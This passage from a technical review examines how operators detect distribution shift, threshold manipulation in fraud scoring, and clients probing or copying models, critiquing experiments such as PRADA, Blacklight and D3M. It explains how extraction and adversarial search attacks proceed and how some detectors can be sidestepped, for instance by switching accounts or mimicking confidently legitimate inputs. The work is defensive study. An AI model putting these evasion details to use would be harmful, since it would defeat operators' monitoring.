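| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 payments move from above to below | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 | −0.41 | −4.1 |
| Searches add 200 payments on each side | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |

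The near-threshold share misses the first change, and the density test misses the second. McCrary warns of the density test's weakness with an example about summer school. If teachers move as many pupils' scores up across the pass mark as down, the density stays smooth and the test detects nothing.

Bunching on one side of a threshold suggests that people know the rule and can steer their scores. In McCrary's model of a training programme with an income limit, some people whose income is slightly over the limit work fewer hours to qualify, which leaves more people than expected just below the limit and fewer just above. On real votes, McCrary's test found no jump in the distribution of vote shares at 50% in popular elections to the US House of Representatives, where voters can hardly coordinate, but strong evidence of one in votes by the House's members, who can bargain with each other.

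A cluster on both sides of the threshold suggests a search, because someone who repeatedly halves an interval to find the threshold gets both approvals and refusals. A one-sided cluster doesn't rule out a search, though. A client who has found the threshold may start sending payments just below it, which makes a two-sided cluster one-sided. Criminals who begin with tiny payments and gradually increase them also approach from below, and may stop at the first refusal.

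A simpler version of the density test looks only at the payments closest to the threshold. If the density does not jump there, each of these payments is about equally likely to be on either side. Of the nearest 100, about 50 should be below, and a split at least as uneven as 65 to 35 has about a 0.4% chance. Bugni, Crippa and Restrepo (2026), in *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs*, extend this to rules with several cut-offs at once, such as minimum grades in both mathematics and English. They group the closest cases by their position along the boundary and test each group as well as the total, because opposite excesses in different places can cancel out in the total.

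A result of "no significant jump" is weak evidence that there is no jump. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, re-examined 45 cut-offs from 36 published studies and found that in over 44% of cases the data could not rule out a 50% upward jump. In very large datasets, even a negligible jump becomes significant, as with the population stability index. Fitzgerald recommends choosing the smallest jump that would matter and testing whether the data rule it out. In the normal row above, the 90% interval for θ runs from −0.16 to 0.16, which rules out a 50% jump (θ = 0.41) but not a 10% jump (θ = 0.10).

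### Innocent causes

Some clients have customers whose scores are naturally close to the threshold, like the shop that sells only last-minute long-haul flights. The share of its queries near the threshold should be high from the start and fairly steady, and its payments should come from many cards with varied amounts. A search for the threshold starts suddenly, and its queries become more and more alike. A new shop has no history to compare with, so the company may have to judge it against similar shops.

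Rounding can also produce a cluster. *Running and Jumping Variables in Regression Discontinuity Designs* gives the example of birth weights, where less healthy children are over-represented at round numbers because hospitals weigh some babies less precisely than others. Prices also cluster at round numbers, and if many similar €250 orders score 0.598, the histogram has a spike just below the threshold. Barreca, Lindo and Waddell, in *Heaping-Induced Bias in Regression-Discontinuity Designs*, found that the usual diagnostics are poorly suited to detecting the bias such heaps cause. A company can check whether other round prices produce similar spikes far from the threshold, because a search would not produce spikes there.

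The scores may be rounded too. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) notes that the common density tests assume a continuous score. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021), a survey of these methods, lists a test by Frandsen for discrete scores. The simplest solution is to log the unrounded score, if the model produces one.

Changing the threshold, or recalibrating how the model's output maps to scores, can put a dense part of the distribution next to the threshold. Either change would affect many clients as soon as it took effect. The company can confirm the cause by running last month's payments through the new settings. If the same cluster appears, the clients haven't changed their behaviour.

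Honest resubmission is the hardest to distinguish from probing, because it is also a series of related queries. Many retries are identical, and the company can remove those by counting only distinct queries. A customer who removes items from a basket until the payment passes will usually stop at the first approval, whereas someone looking for the limit has a reason to continue, since an approval shows only that the limit is above that amount. Client C in the first example had €240 approved before trying €260, which fits probing slightly better, but three payments are too few to tell.

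Repeated attempts can be dishonest even when the client already knows the cut-off. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, found that loan officers who were paid by volume used multiple trials to move loans over the cut-off, and that additional trials predicted default. Once its fraud labels arrive, a payment company could similarly check whether payments approved after several attempts are fraudulent more often than payments with the same score approved on the first attempt.

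## Controlled experiments on detecting distribution shift

Theory can give a test's false-positive rate on unchanged traffic, but not its chance of detecting a change of unknown form. To estimate that chance, researchers alter part of a fixed dataset in a known way and count how often a monitor raises an alert. Because they have all the labels, they can also check whether each change made the model less accurate.

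### Which tests detect injected shifts

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran an early comparison of tests for distribution shift that later studies build on. They used the small photos of CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. They shifted the data by adding noise to images, rotating them, removing examples of one class, or making adversarial changes, which are small alterations computed to make a model err. Most shifts were applied to 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They then tested between 10 and 10,000 new images against unaltered ones at the 5% significance level.

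Each image consists of hundreds or thousands of pixel values, so most of the methods compressed it before testing. The most successful method used the outputs of an ordinary image classifier. The classifier gives each image ten probabilities, one per class, and a KS test compares the old and new distributions of each probability. Ten tests at the 5% level would raise too many false alarms, so Rabanser and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests, and ran each test at 0.5%.

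The table gives the share of shifted batches that some of the methods detected, averaged over all the injected shifts:

| Method | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier's probabilities, KS tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, KS tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Compression by an untrained neural network, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
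| Classifier two-sample test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

This is convenient for operators because a deployed classifier already computes these probabilities. Separate KS tests could have missed changes in how features combine, but they may have done so well because each probability depends on many pixels. A fraud model returns one score instead of ten probabilities, so the advantage could be smaller there.

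The averages cover very different shifts. With 1,000 images, the best-performing method detected 97% of the large rotations and displacements but only 10% of the cases with faint noise. It detected a missing or depleted class 40% of the time. The mildest version of that shift removes a tenth of the zeros, which lowers their share of all digits from about 10% to 9.1%. In a batch of 1,000, chance alone moves the share by about one percentage point, so no test could reliably detect that drop.

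Shifts that affected a smaller share of images were also harder to detect. With 1,000 images, the winning method detected 84% of shifts that affected all of them and 54% of those that affected a tenth. Many attacks on a payment company would affect much less than a tenth of its traffic. Rabanser and colleagues warn that their methods aren't a defence against an adversary, because many different inputs have the same compressed form and an attacker could switch between them without changing that form.

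### Shifts that do no harm

Some of the shifts the tests detected did not affect accuracy. In one experiment, the reference data showed 100 objects from one side and the new data showed them from the other. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier recognised the objects as well as before.

The tests also detected a shift that nobody had injected, between the training and test images that MNIST comes divided into. Researchers generally treat this division as random. Many of the most unusual test images were sixes. The sixes in the training images lean slightly to the right, while those in the test images are more open and centred. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion. The difference is real but too small to matter to a classifier, so an operator who investigated this alert would have wasted their time.

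Rabanser and colleagues also used the classifier two-sample test to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. The classifier ranks new images by how confidently it can tell them from old ones. A person labels the top-ranked images, and the operator checks how often the deployed model gets them wrong. They report that this needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there are images, so 10 to 100 labels could be enough for a batch of 10,000.

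The method measures accuracy on the most unusual inputs, which can differ from accuracy on all traffic. If 1% of payments are of a new kind and the model gets half of them wrong, the labelled sample will suggest a severe problem, but the overall error rate has risen by at most half a percentage point. Payments are also harder to label than photos, because nobody can tell whether a payment is fraudulent just by looking at it.

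### Thirty quiet days

In July 2026, Singh tested how often common monitors raise alerts when nothing has changed. The data came from Adult Income, a public table with 14 features and about 30,000 rows after cleaning. Each day's simulated traffic was a random batch from the same table as the reference data, so every alert was a false alarm. Singh simulated 30 days at each batch size and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

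Besides PSI, KS, MMD and a classifier two-sample test, the study included the least-squares density difference (LSDD), which estimates the difference between two densities directly. The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm:

| Batch size | PSI | Classifier test | KS | LSDD | MMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 30.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
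| 150 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Singh concludes that PSI is suitable only for batches of more than about 200. The fixed alarm level of 0.2 does suit larger batches better, but the false alarms persisted at larger batch sizes than the chi-squared approximation predicts. Assuming ten well-filled bins and 14 independent features, the approximation predicts about 30 false-alarm days at a batch size of 50, 7 at 100 and 0.2 at 150.

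Sparse bins may explain the difference, because one empty bin can add almost 0.2 to PSI, and larger batches are more likely to include rare categories. The safe batch size would then depend on how many rare categories a table has, so 200 would not be a general rule.

The results for KS are harder to believe. Singh reports between 0 and 0.4 false-alarm days in 30. If each of 14 independent features has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will raise an alert on 51% of days, or about 15 days in 30. Some reduction makes sense, because the KS test produces fewer false alarms than its nominal rate on features that take few values. For an evenly split yes-or-no feature, its real false-positive rate is about 0.7%. But age takes dozens of values, and testing it alone at the 5% level should give nearly 1.5 false-alarm days in 30.

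The effect of the Bonferroni correction is also doubtful. According to the text and a chart caption, it greatly reduced false alarms for KS, LSDD and MMD, but in the detailed tables the corrected and uncorrected counts are identical for all three methods at all ten batch sizes. The paper also gives the corrected level as 0.007, but 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036. MMD and LSDD each test all the features at once, so they don't involve 14 tests to correct for.

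The most likely explanation seems to be that the supposedly uncorrected runs also used a strict significance level. MMD and LSDD computed their p-values from 100 shuffles. At a level of 0.007, they would raise an alert only if none of the shuffles reached the observed value, which happens by chance about 1% of the time, or an average of 0.3 days in 30. The reported averages over all batch sizes are 0.2 days for MMD and 0.3 days for LSDD. At the 5% level, both should have been about 1.5 days.

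Singh recommends KS as a reliable default. An operator who followed this advice and ran 14 uncorrected tests a day could get a false alarm every few days, or every other day if most features were continuous.

Singh also injected a real change by gradually raising everyone's age over ten days. The table gives the share of those days on which each monitor raised an alert, apparently with batches of 200:

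| Final rise in age | KS | PSI | LSDD | Classifier test | MMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 30% | 40% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 years | 68% | 66% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 years | 90% | 84% | 74% | 46% | 0% |

If the KS runs did use a strict level, the correction did little harm here, since KS still detected the largest change within two days on average. MMD never detected anything. The description of the data preparation doesn't mention rescaling the features, so those with large values may have dominated the distances and hidden the change in age. The comparison also favours monitors that check features separately, because only one feature changed.

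### Watching only the region of doubt

An operator can avoid some alerts about harmless shifts by ignoring changes far from the model's decision boundary. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, proposed tracking margin density, the share of queries about which the model is unsure. One of the models they used was a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the boundary w·x + b = 0 and has a margin on each side of it. For this model,

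margin density = (number of queries with |w·x + b| ≤ 1) / (number of queries)

If a model gives probabilities instead, a query counts as uncertain when the probabilities of the two classes differ by at most a set amount, typically 0.5. With 0.5, the margin contains every query with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. If the model's decision threshold is also 0.5, the share of queries in the margin is a near-threshold share with a very wide band.

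The monitor updates a moving average after each query:

MD_t = λ MD_{t−1} + (1 − λ) S_t

Here S_t is 1 if the query falls in the margin and 0 otherwise, and λ is (N − 1)/N for a chosen window size N. With N at 500, each new query has a weight of 0.2%. The monitor raises an alert when MD_t moves more than a set number of standard deviations (two in the experiments) from its reference value in either direction. Suppose the reference value is 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the true share jumps to 5%. The average then takes about 200 queries to reach the alert level of 3%. After an alert, the operator obtains N labels and retrains the model only if its accuracy has fallen.

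Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on six public tables. Halfway through each one, they swapped values between features for one of the two classes. In the harmful version they scrambled the quarter of the features that were most informative, which cut accuracy by 9 to 40 percentage points. In the harmless version they scrambled the least informative quarter, and accuracy changed by less than 2 points. They compared margin density with a monitor that had every label and one that compared histograms of all the features:

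| Monitor | Harmful changes detected | False alarms in the same streams | Alerts in streams with a harmless change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, with every label | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin density | 6 of 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature histograms | 6 of 6 | 6 | 12 |

Two versions of margin density, one using a support vector machine and the other a group of decision trees, had the same counts. The result is good evidence that a monitor can ignore features the model hardly uses. It is much weaker evidence about false alarms over months of traffic, because the 12 streams together contained only about 220,000 rows. The alarm level of two standard deviations also does not guarantee any average run length.

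The injected changes also suited the method. When only some informative features change, the changed and unchanged ones point to different answers, and the model becomes unsure. Sethi and Kantardzic's method relies on this disagreement, so the model has to spread its weight over many features. When they used a logistic regression that kept only a few, the method raised no alert on a stream of phishing websites, and accuracy was 86.9%, the same as for a model that was never updated.

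Margin density cannot detect a change that makes the model wrong but leaves it confident. In one of their artificial examples, all the features shifted together and moved the data across the decision boundary. The error rate rose by 50 percentage points, while margin density fell by 5 points for the support vector machine and didn't change for the trees. They consider changes this extreme rare. But a thief who imitates ordinary grocery shopping has the same effect on a small scale, because the model scores the thief's payments close to 0. A pure concept shift also leaves margin density unchanged. A client probing the threshold, on the other hand, can raise margin density without changing the model's accuracy.

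On four streams of spam, phishing and network attacks that already contained changes, margin density raised two false alarms and the histogram monitor raised seven. Both needed labels for only 5% to 22% of the rows. Nobody knows exactly when these streams changed, so missed changes are hard to count. On the phishing stream, the monitor that had every label detected two drops in accuracy, while margin density led to only one retraining.

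### Disagreement between plausible models

More recent methods also try to raise alerts only for harmful shifts. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced D3M, which measures how much plausible versions of a model disagree. When versions that fit the old data about equally well give different answers on new queries, the old data don't determine the right answers, and the model may be wrong.

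D3M needs a neural network whose last layer gives a range of plausible outputs for each query instead of a single one. The operator then calibrates the monitor on held-out data:

1. Draw a batch of, say, 50 old queries and record the model's usual answers.
2. Sample 5,000 alternative sets of answers from the range of plausible outputs.
3. Find the set that disagrees most often with the usual answers, and record its rate of disagreement.
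4. Repeat this for 1,000 batches to learn how high the rate gets on normal data.

In deployment, D3M computes the same number for each new batch and raises an alert if that number is above the 90th percentile of the calibration values. This sets the false-positive rate at about 10% per batch. The monitor doesn't need the training data after calibration, which is useful to a hospital that may not be allowed to keep the data.

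Nguyen and colleagues prove that an idealised version detects harmful shifts without flagging harmless ones, but the proof assumes that the correct answer for any given input stays the same, which excludes concept shift. Even under this assumption, detection can fail at any sample size if the plausible models disagree at least as much on old data as on new data.

The practical version of D3M is also closer to a confidence measure than the theory suggests. It draws each alternative answer at random from the predicted probabilities, so with the settings used for two of the three public datasets, the chance that an alternative differs from the usual answer is one minus the model's confidence. Like margin density, D3M should therefore miss errors that the model makes confidently.

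The experiments compared eight monitors on shifts that came from how people had collected the data. A heart disease model moved from patients in Cleveland and Hungary to patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. A model trained on CIFAR-10 received photos from CIFAR-10.1, a later collection meant to match the original. A model that looks for cancer in tissue slides received slides from a new hospital. All three models became less accurate, so an alert was correct. The table gives detection rates with 50 queries:

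| Monitor | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Tissue slides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron (also based on disagreement) | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Uncertainty of a group of models | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Mahalanobis distance, adjusted for shared background | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
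| H-divergence (compares fitted densities) | 37% | 4% | 23% |

Detectron did better than D3M on two of the datasets, but it needs the training data and has to train new models during deployment. D3M's results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points on heart disease with 50 queries. With 200 queries, D3M detected at least 99% of the shifts on every dataset.

Two choices make these rates optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs with a false-positive rate below 10% on normal data, and kept starting new runs until ten qualified. An operator could do the same using only held-out normal data. The researchers also chose the settings that gave the highest detection rate on the shifts being tested, which an operator can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet.

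They also tested D3M on hospital records from more than 200,000 patients, with a model that predicts death within 14 days. When they trained the model on earlier patients and applied it to successive half-years up to 2021, its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alerts. To create a harmful shift, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed in patients over 85, whose death rate was almost ten times as high. Performance fell, and all the monitors detected the change. Almost any monitor should detect an age difference of more than 30 years, so the test on successive half-years is more informative.

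### Adding a few labels

A monitor that has some labels can detect errors the model makes confidently. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with guesses from a second model. At each step, they estimate the deployed model's error rate as

η × (guessed error rate on unlabelled queries) + (true error rate on labelled queries) − η × (guessed error rate on labelled queries)

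where η sets how much to rely on the guesses. Take η as 1, and suppose the second model's guesses imply an error rate of 8% on the unlabelled queries. On the labelled ones, they imply 6%, but the true rate is 9%. The guesses were 3 points too low where the operator could check them, so the estimate is 8% + 9% − 6% = 11%.

The correction works on average no matter how bad the second model is. The monitor raises an alert when a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. As with the betting methods, the bounds limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. In most experiments that limit was 25%, which is high for a monitor that might trigger retraining.

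The guarantee that Zhang and colleagues call assumption-free requires the labelled queries to be a random sample of current traffic. Fraud disputes aren't a random sample, but random checks by analysts, as in Deng's scheme, come closer to one.

The experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled queries per step. In one experiment, the noise in CIFAR-10 photos gradually increased, and the average error rate exceeded the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alert at about step 760, compared with 800 for an earlier monitor that used only the labels. A monitor without any labels raised no alert. In another experiment, a small language model received harder questions from step 200, and its average error rate exceeded the limit at step 280. The new monitor raised an alert at about step 500 and the labels-only monitor at about step 530.

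The unlabelled queries therefore shortened the delay by 20% in the first case and 12% in the second, a modest gain from having 16 times as many queries. Zhang and colleagues explain that the guesses make the estimate less noisy but also widen the range of values it can take. With η at 1, a single estimate can lie anywhere between −100% and 200%, and the bounds have to allow for that. The method is faster than labels alone only when the reduction in noise outweighs the wider range. A better second model shortens the delay. On the questions, the average time to an alert was 450 steps with GPT-4.1, compared with 509 for a small open model.

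Averaging errors since deployment also delays alerts about late changes. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 20%, and the tolerance is 5 points. The average doesn't pass 10% until step 1,500, so even a monitor that knew every error rate exactly would take 500 steps to raise an alert. Zhang and colleagues chose this average because they want to detect lasting damage rather than brief spikes, but an operator with years of stable traffic would need to restart the average regularly.

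### From injected shifts to real ones

A detection rate for injected shifts depends on which shifts the researchers chose to inject. The best method in Rabanser and colleagues' comparison detected 47% of injected shifts with 50 images. In the D3M experiments, a monitor of the same kind as that method detected the move to CIFAR-10.1 only 12% of the time, barely above the permitted false-positive rate of 10%. CIFAR-10.1 consists of new, unaltered photos on which models do slightly worse, which is probably closer to what happens to a deployed model over a year than added noise or rotation. The ranking of monitors also varies between datasets. The classifier two-sample test came first on heart disease but was no better than chance on CIFAR-10.1.

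Most of the harmful changes in these experiments, such as noise, scrambled features and slides from an unfamiliar hospital, also tend to lower a model's confidence. This favours monitors based on confidence. The results would probably be very different in an experiment where thieves copied the purchases that the model most confidently classifies as legitimate.

The quiet periods are artificial too. Singh's 30 days were independent random batches from one table, without weekends, new merchants or customers who retry a payment. False-alarm counts from such data probably underestimate those in deployment, because real traffic adds harmless shifts.

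To predict alert precision, an operator would also need to know what share of real shifts are harmful. Suppose a monitor raises an alert on 90% of harmful shifts and 10% of harmless ones. If half of all shifts are harmful, 90% of its alerts will be for harmful shifts. If only one in 20 is harmful, that figure falls to 32%. Researchers who inject shifts choose how many are harmful, so their experiments can't estimate the share among real shifts.

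## Controlled experiments on detecting probing clients

Researchers test detectors of probing much as they test detectors of distribution shift. They run a known probing program against their own model and count how many queries it sends before the detector raises an alert. They then run ordinary data through the same detector to count false alarms. Some probing programs copy the model by collecting enough answers to build a substitute. Others look for an adversarial change that flips the decision on one input. The experiments use small models for tabular and image data, not payment models or the hosted language models that copying campaigns have also targeted.

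### Queries near a boundary

The most direct approach is to count queries near the point where the decision changes. *Fraternal Twins* tested this on decision trees, which ask a series of questions about an input's features and end in a leaf that gives the answer. A tree therefore has a boundary around every leaf instead of a single decision threshold. The copying program in the experiment finds these boundaries one feature at a time, by repeatedly halving the range it searches.

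The detector marks a band along each boundary, called a security margin, whose width depends on how the training data are spread. For each leaf, it computes the fraction of queries that fell in the band. It then averages these fractions over all leaves and raises an alert when the average exceeds 0.3. The researchers tested it on five small public datasets and blocked the program at the first alert:

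| Dataset | Leaves in the tree (average) | Queries needed to copy the whole tree | Queries before blocking | Leaves copied by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris | 5 | 108 | 38 | 9% |
| Carseats | 13 | 871 | 148 | 20% |
| College | 19 | 2,216 | 244 | 10% |
| Orange Juice | 59 | 4,804 | 846 | 20% |
| Wine Quality | 89 | 9,615 | 978 | 11% |

To simulate an honest client, the researchers submitted the half of each dataset that they had not used to build the tree. They did this for five random splits of each of five datasets, and the average ended at 0.2 or below in all 25 sequences. With only 25 honest sequences, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 11% per client.

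These figures are also for the end of each sequence, but an operator would check throughout. The average is very noisy at first, because a leaf that has received only one query has a fraction of either 0 or 1. If an honest client puts 20% of its queries in the band and has sent one query to each of five leaves, the average exceeds 0.3 with a probability of 26%. Requiring a minimum number of queries per leaf would avoid most of these early false alarms but delay correct alarms. A payment model with a single threshold has less of this problem, because all of a client's queries count towards one fraction.

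### Distances between a client's queries

A detector can also look for probing without knowing where the boundaries are. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) did this by examining the distances between a client's queries. They expected an honest client's distances to roughly follow a normal distribution, as distances between random points in a bounded space do. Programs that copy a model often create artificial queries by altering earlier ones in fixed steps, which makes certain distances far too common to fit that distribution.

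PRADA processes each client's queries as follows:

1. Find the distance from the new query to the nearest stored query that received the same answer, and record it.
2. Store the new query too, unless it is unusually close to one already stored.
3. Once there are more than 100 distances, discard any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean.
4. Compute the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W for the rest, and raise an alert if it is below the alarm level.

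The statistic is

W = (Σ a_i x_(i))² / Σ (x_i − x̄)²

where x_(i) is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean, and the constants a_i come from the values one would expect in a normal sample. W is close to 1 for normally distributed distances and lower for others.

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on models that recognise handwritten digits and road signs. They used two existing copying programs, named here after their first authors, Papernot and Tramèr, and two of their own, T-RND and COLOR. The last four columns show how many queries each program sent before the alert:

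| Model | Alarm level | False-positive rate | Papernot | T-RND | COLOR | Tramèr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 0.95 | 0% | 120 | 140 | not run | 5,560 |
| Road signs | 0.87 | 0% | 430 | missed | 550 | 5,020 |
| Road signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | 430 | missed | 480 | 5,020 |
| Road signs | 0.94 | 0.1%, excluding sequences of one sign | 430 | 440 | 440 | 5,020 |

The number of queries PRADA needed to detect each program varied widely, mostly because the programs started sending artificial queries at different points. Tramèr's program first sent 5,000 random images. The others first sent ordinary images, 100 for digits and 430 for road signs. Counting from the first artificial digit, PRADA detected two of the programs within 20 to 40 queries.

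Even so, the alert can come after much of the copying is done. A substitute trained on only the 100 ordinary digits already agreed with the original model on 83% of test images. About 100,000 more queries raised this to 98%. The early alert was more useful for road signs, because the substitute agreed on only 32% of images at that stage.

The false-positive rate here is the fraction of 50-query blocks with at least one alert. Each simulated honest client sent 6,000 images, or 120 blocks, so a rate of 0.6% means about 0.7 affected blocks per client. Most of these clients sent randomly chosen images, but Juuti and colleagues also simulated a car that photographs the same sign 30 times as it approaches. Photos in each sequence are close to each other and far from all other photos, so their distances aren't normally distributed. At an alarm level of 0.94, the only one that caught every program,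 PRADA raised many false alarms on these sequences. Juuti and colleagues accept that this may rule it out for some uses.

PRADA would probably work poorly on payments too. A shop that sells thousands of identical €50 gift cards produces many distances between queries that are close to zero, so the distances would not be normally distributed even if every purchase were honest.

### Resemblance to earlier queries

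An attacker searching for an adversarial change sends long runs of nearly identical images, which a detector can look for. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, trained a neural network to turn each image into 256 numbers, so that slightly altered versions of a picture get similar numbers and different pictures don't. For every new query, their detector computes the mean distance to the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account. If this mean is too small, the detector raises an alert and the operator cancels the account.

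The researchers set the alarm level so that 0.1% of the training images would cause an alert if someone sent them all in random order. They then ran two search programs against a model trained on CIFAR-10. Both always succeeded eventually. One needed 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 alerts, and the other needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288.

That is about one alert per 51 queries, the detector's maximum rate, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears its memory after each alert. The defence therefore amounts to making an attacker use a new account every 51 queries. Getting 288 accounts may be prohibitive if each requires a verified bank card, but free accounts would hardly slow anyone down.

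A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per query is high for a system that cancels accounts. If false alarms were independent, an honest client would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one in 1,000 queries. The real figure may be lower, because Chen and colleagues set the detection threshold with up to 50,000 images in memory, and a client with a shorter history has fewer stored images that a new query could resemble by chance. They acknowledge that a lower rate may be necessary in practice.

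*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with earlier queries from all accounts, so a client gains nothing by switching accounts. This requires a much faster comparison. Blacklight first rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes very small alterations. It then slides a window of 20 or 50 values along the image and computes a hash of each window, a short code that changes completely if any value in the window changes. A CIFAR-10 photo has 3,053 windows of 20 values, and Blacklight keeps 50 of the hashes as the photo's fingerprint. It raises an alert if a new query shares more than 25 hashes with any earlier query.

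Changing part of an image leaves most windows intact, so two versions of a photo share many hashes, while unrelated photos share almost none. A table of hashes also makes the search fast, so comparing a fingerprint with 100,000 earlier ones takes a few milliseconds. A million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes.

Li and colleagues tested the Blacklight detector against five query-based attacks on four image datasets, and it detected every attack. Four of the attacks triggered an alert within two to seven queries on average. The fifth, which starts from a very different image and changes it slowly, took 19 to 48. When the operator refused every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The false-positive rate on test images was below 0.1%.

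They also compared the two detectors on CIFAR-10:

| | Chen and colleagues | Blacklight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack queries flagged | 1.0% to 1.8% | 69% to 99.6% |
| Attacks that succeeded when the operator refused flagged queries | 78% to 100% | 0% |

The older detector clears its memory after each alert, so it can never flag more than about 2% of queries, which puts it at a disadvantage in the comparison. Clearing the memory makes sense if each alert ends an account, but not if the operator only refuses the flagged query. The results still show that refusing queries is a workable response when a detector flags nearly all of them. Refusal also harms honest clients less, since they lose one answer instead of their account.

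Both teams measured false alarms on collections of distinct photos. Real clients also send near-duplicates, such as successive frames from a security camera or the same product photo in two sizes. Blacklight would also match copies of the same popular picture uploaded by two strangers.

### Serial correlation in the scores

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (June 2026) proposed a way to tell a search from harmless queries that resemble one. A searching program uses each answer to choose its next query, so the model's scores tend to drift in some direction. They expected the scores of similar but unrelated queries to rise and fall at random.

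Their detector has two stages. The first collects similar queries into groups with a fingerprint like Blacklight's, but with coarser rounding, so that it catches more attacks and also more look-alikes. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the second stage takes the answer that the model gave to the first query and lists the probability it assigned to that answer for each query in the group. It applies the Ljung–Box test to this list:

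Q = n(n + 2) Σ r_k² / (n − k)

n is the number of queries, and r_k is the correlation between scores k places apart. The sum runs over the first few values of k. A large Q means scores depend on earlier ones. The detector raises an alert if the p-value is below 0.025. With 15 queries and only neighbouring scores compared, an alert would require a correlation of about 0.53.

For the main test, Lee and colleagues mixed attack queries with ordinary photos and camera stills. They compared their detector with Blacklight at its default settings and with a version tuned for accuracy. The table gives averages over five search programs:

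| | CIFAR-10: detection rate | CIFAR-10: false-positive rate | ImageNet: detection rate | ImageNet: false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-stage detector | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Blacklight, default | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Blacklight, tuned | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

The detection rate here is probably the fraction of attack queries flagged, and the false-positive rate is probably based on the normal queries flagged. The paper defines them this way elsewhere, and the numbers fit. Its description of this test instead defines both as fractions of the flagged queries, but the two rates would then have to add up to 1, and neither 1.00 and 0.06 nor 0.91 and 0.42 do.

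If 0.06 were the fraction of flagged queries that are normal, 94% of alerts would be correct, but if it is the fraction of normal queries that are flagged, precision depends on how common attacks are. The test stream seems to have contained 1,000 attack queries and 7,000 normal ones, although the paper also mentions streams of about 30,000. With one attack query in eight, the two-stage detector's precision on ImageNet is about 70%, compared with 24% for default Blacklight. If only one query in 1,000 came from an attack, its precision would be under 2%.

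Blacklight's false-positive rate of 42% is also surprising, because Li and colleagues had reported less than 0.1% on test images. Camera stills made up 2,000 of the 7,000 normal queries, so even if Blacklight flagged all of them, it must also have flagged about 19% of the ordinary ImageNet photos. The two teams may have used different versions or settings, but the gap is too large for an operator to rely on either figure.

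A further test used separate sequences of 50 queries, 100 of each kind. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged on ImageNet:

| Kind of sequence | Two-stage detector | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | 100 | 100 | 41 |
| Random photos | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| One photo with varying noise | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 0 | 96 | 0 |

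The results on CIFAR-10 were similar. (The paper gives default Blacklight an accuracy of only 0.26 and 0.28 on the two collections, but that leaves out its 100 correct detections on each. The counts themselves give 0.51 and 0.53.)

The two-stage detector's results are very good, perhaps better than its second stage can explain. If all 200 sequences of noisy photos and stills had reached the Ljung–Box test for serial correlation, about five should have had p-values below 0.025 by chance. The first stage probably left many of them ungrouped, so it is hard to say how much the test contributed.

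Successive stills were the right kind of look-alike to try, but the road signs from the PRADA experiments would be a harder test. The model probably becomes steadily more confident as a car approaches a sign, so 30 photos of one sign could be similar and have serially correlated scores. The same could happen when somebody walks slowly towards a security camera. In payments, a customer who removes items from a basket one at a time would produce steadily falling scores, though few customers would try 15 times.

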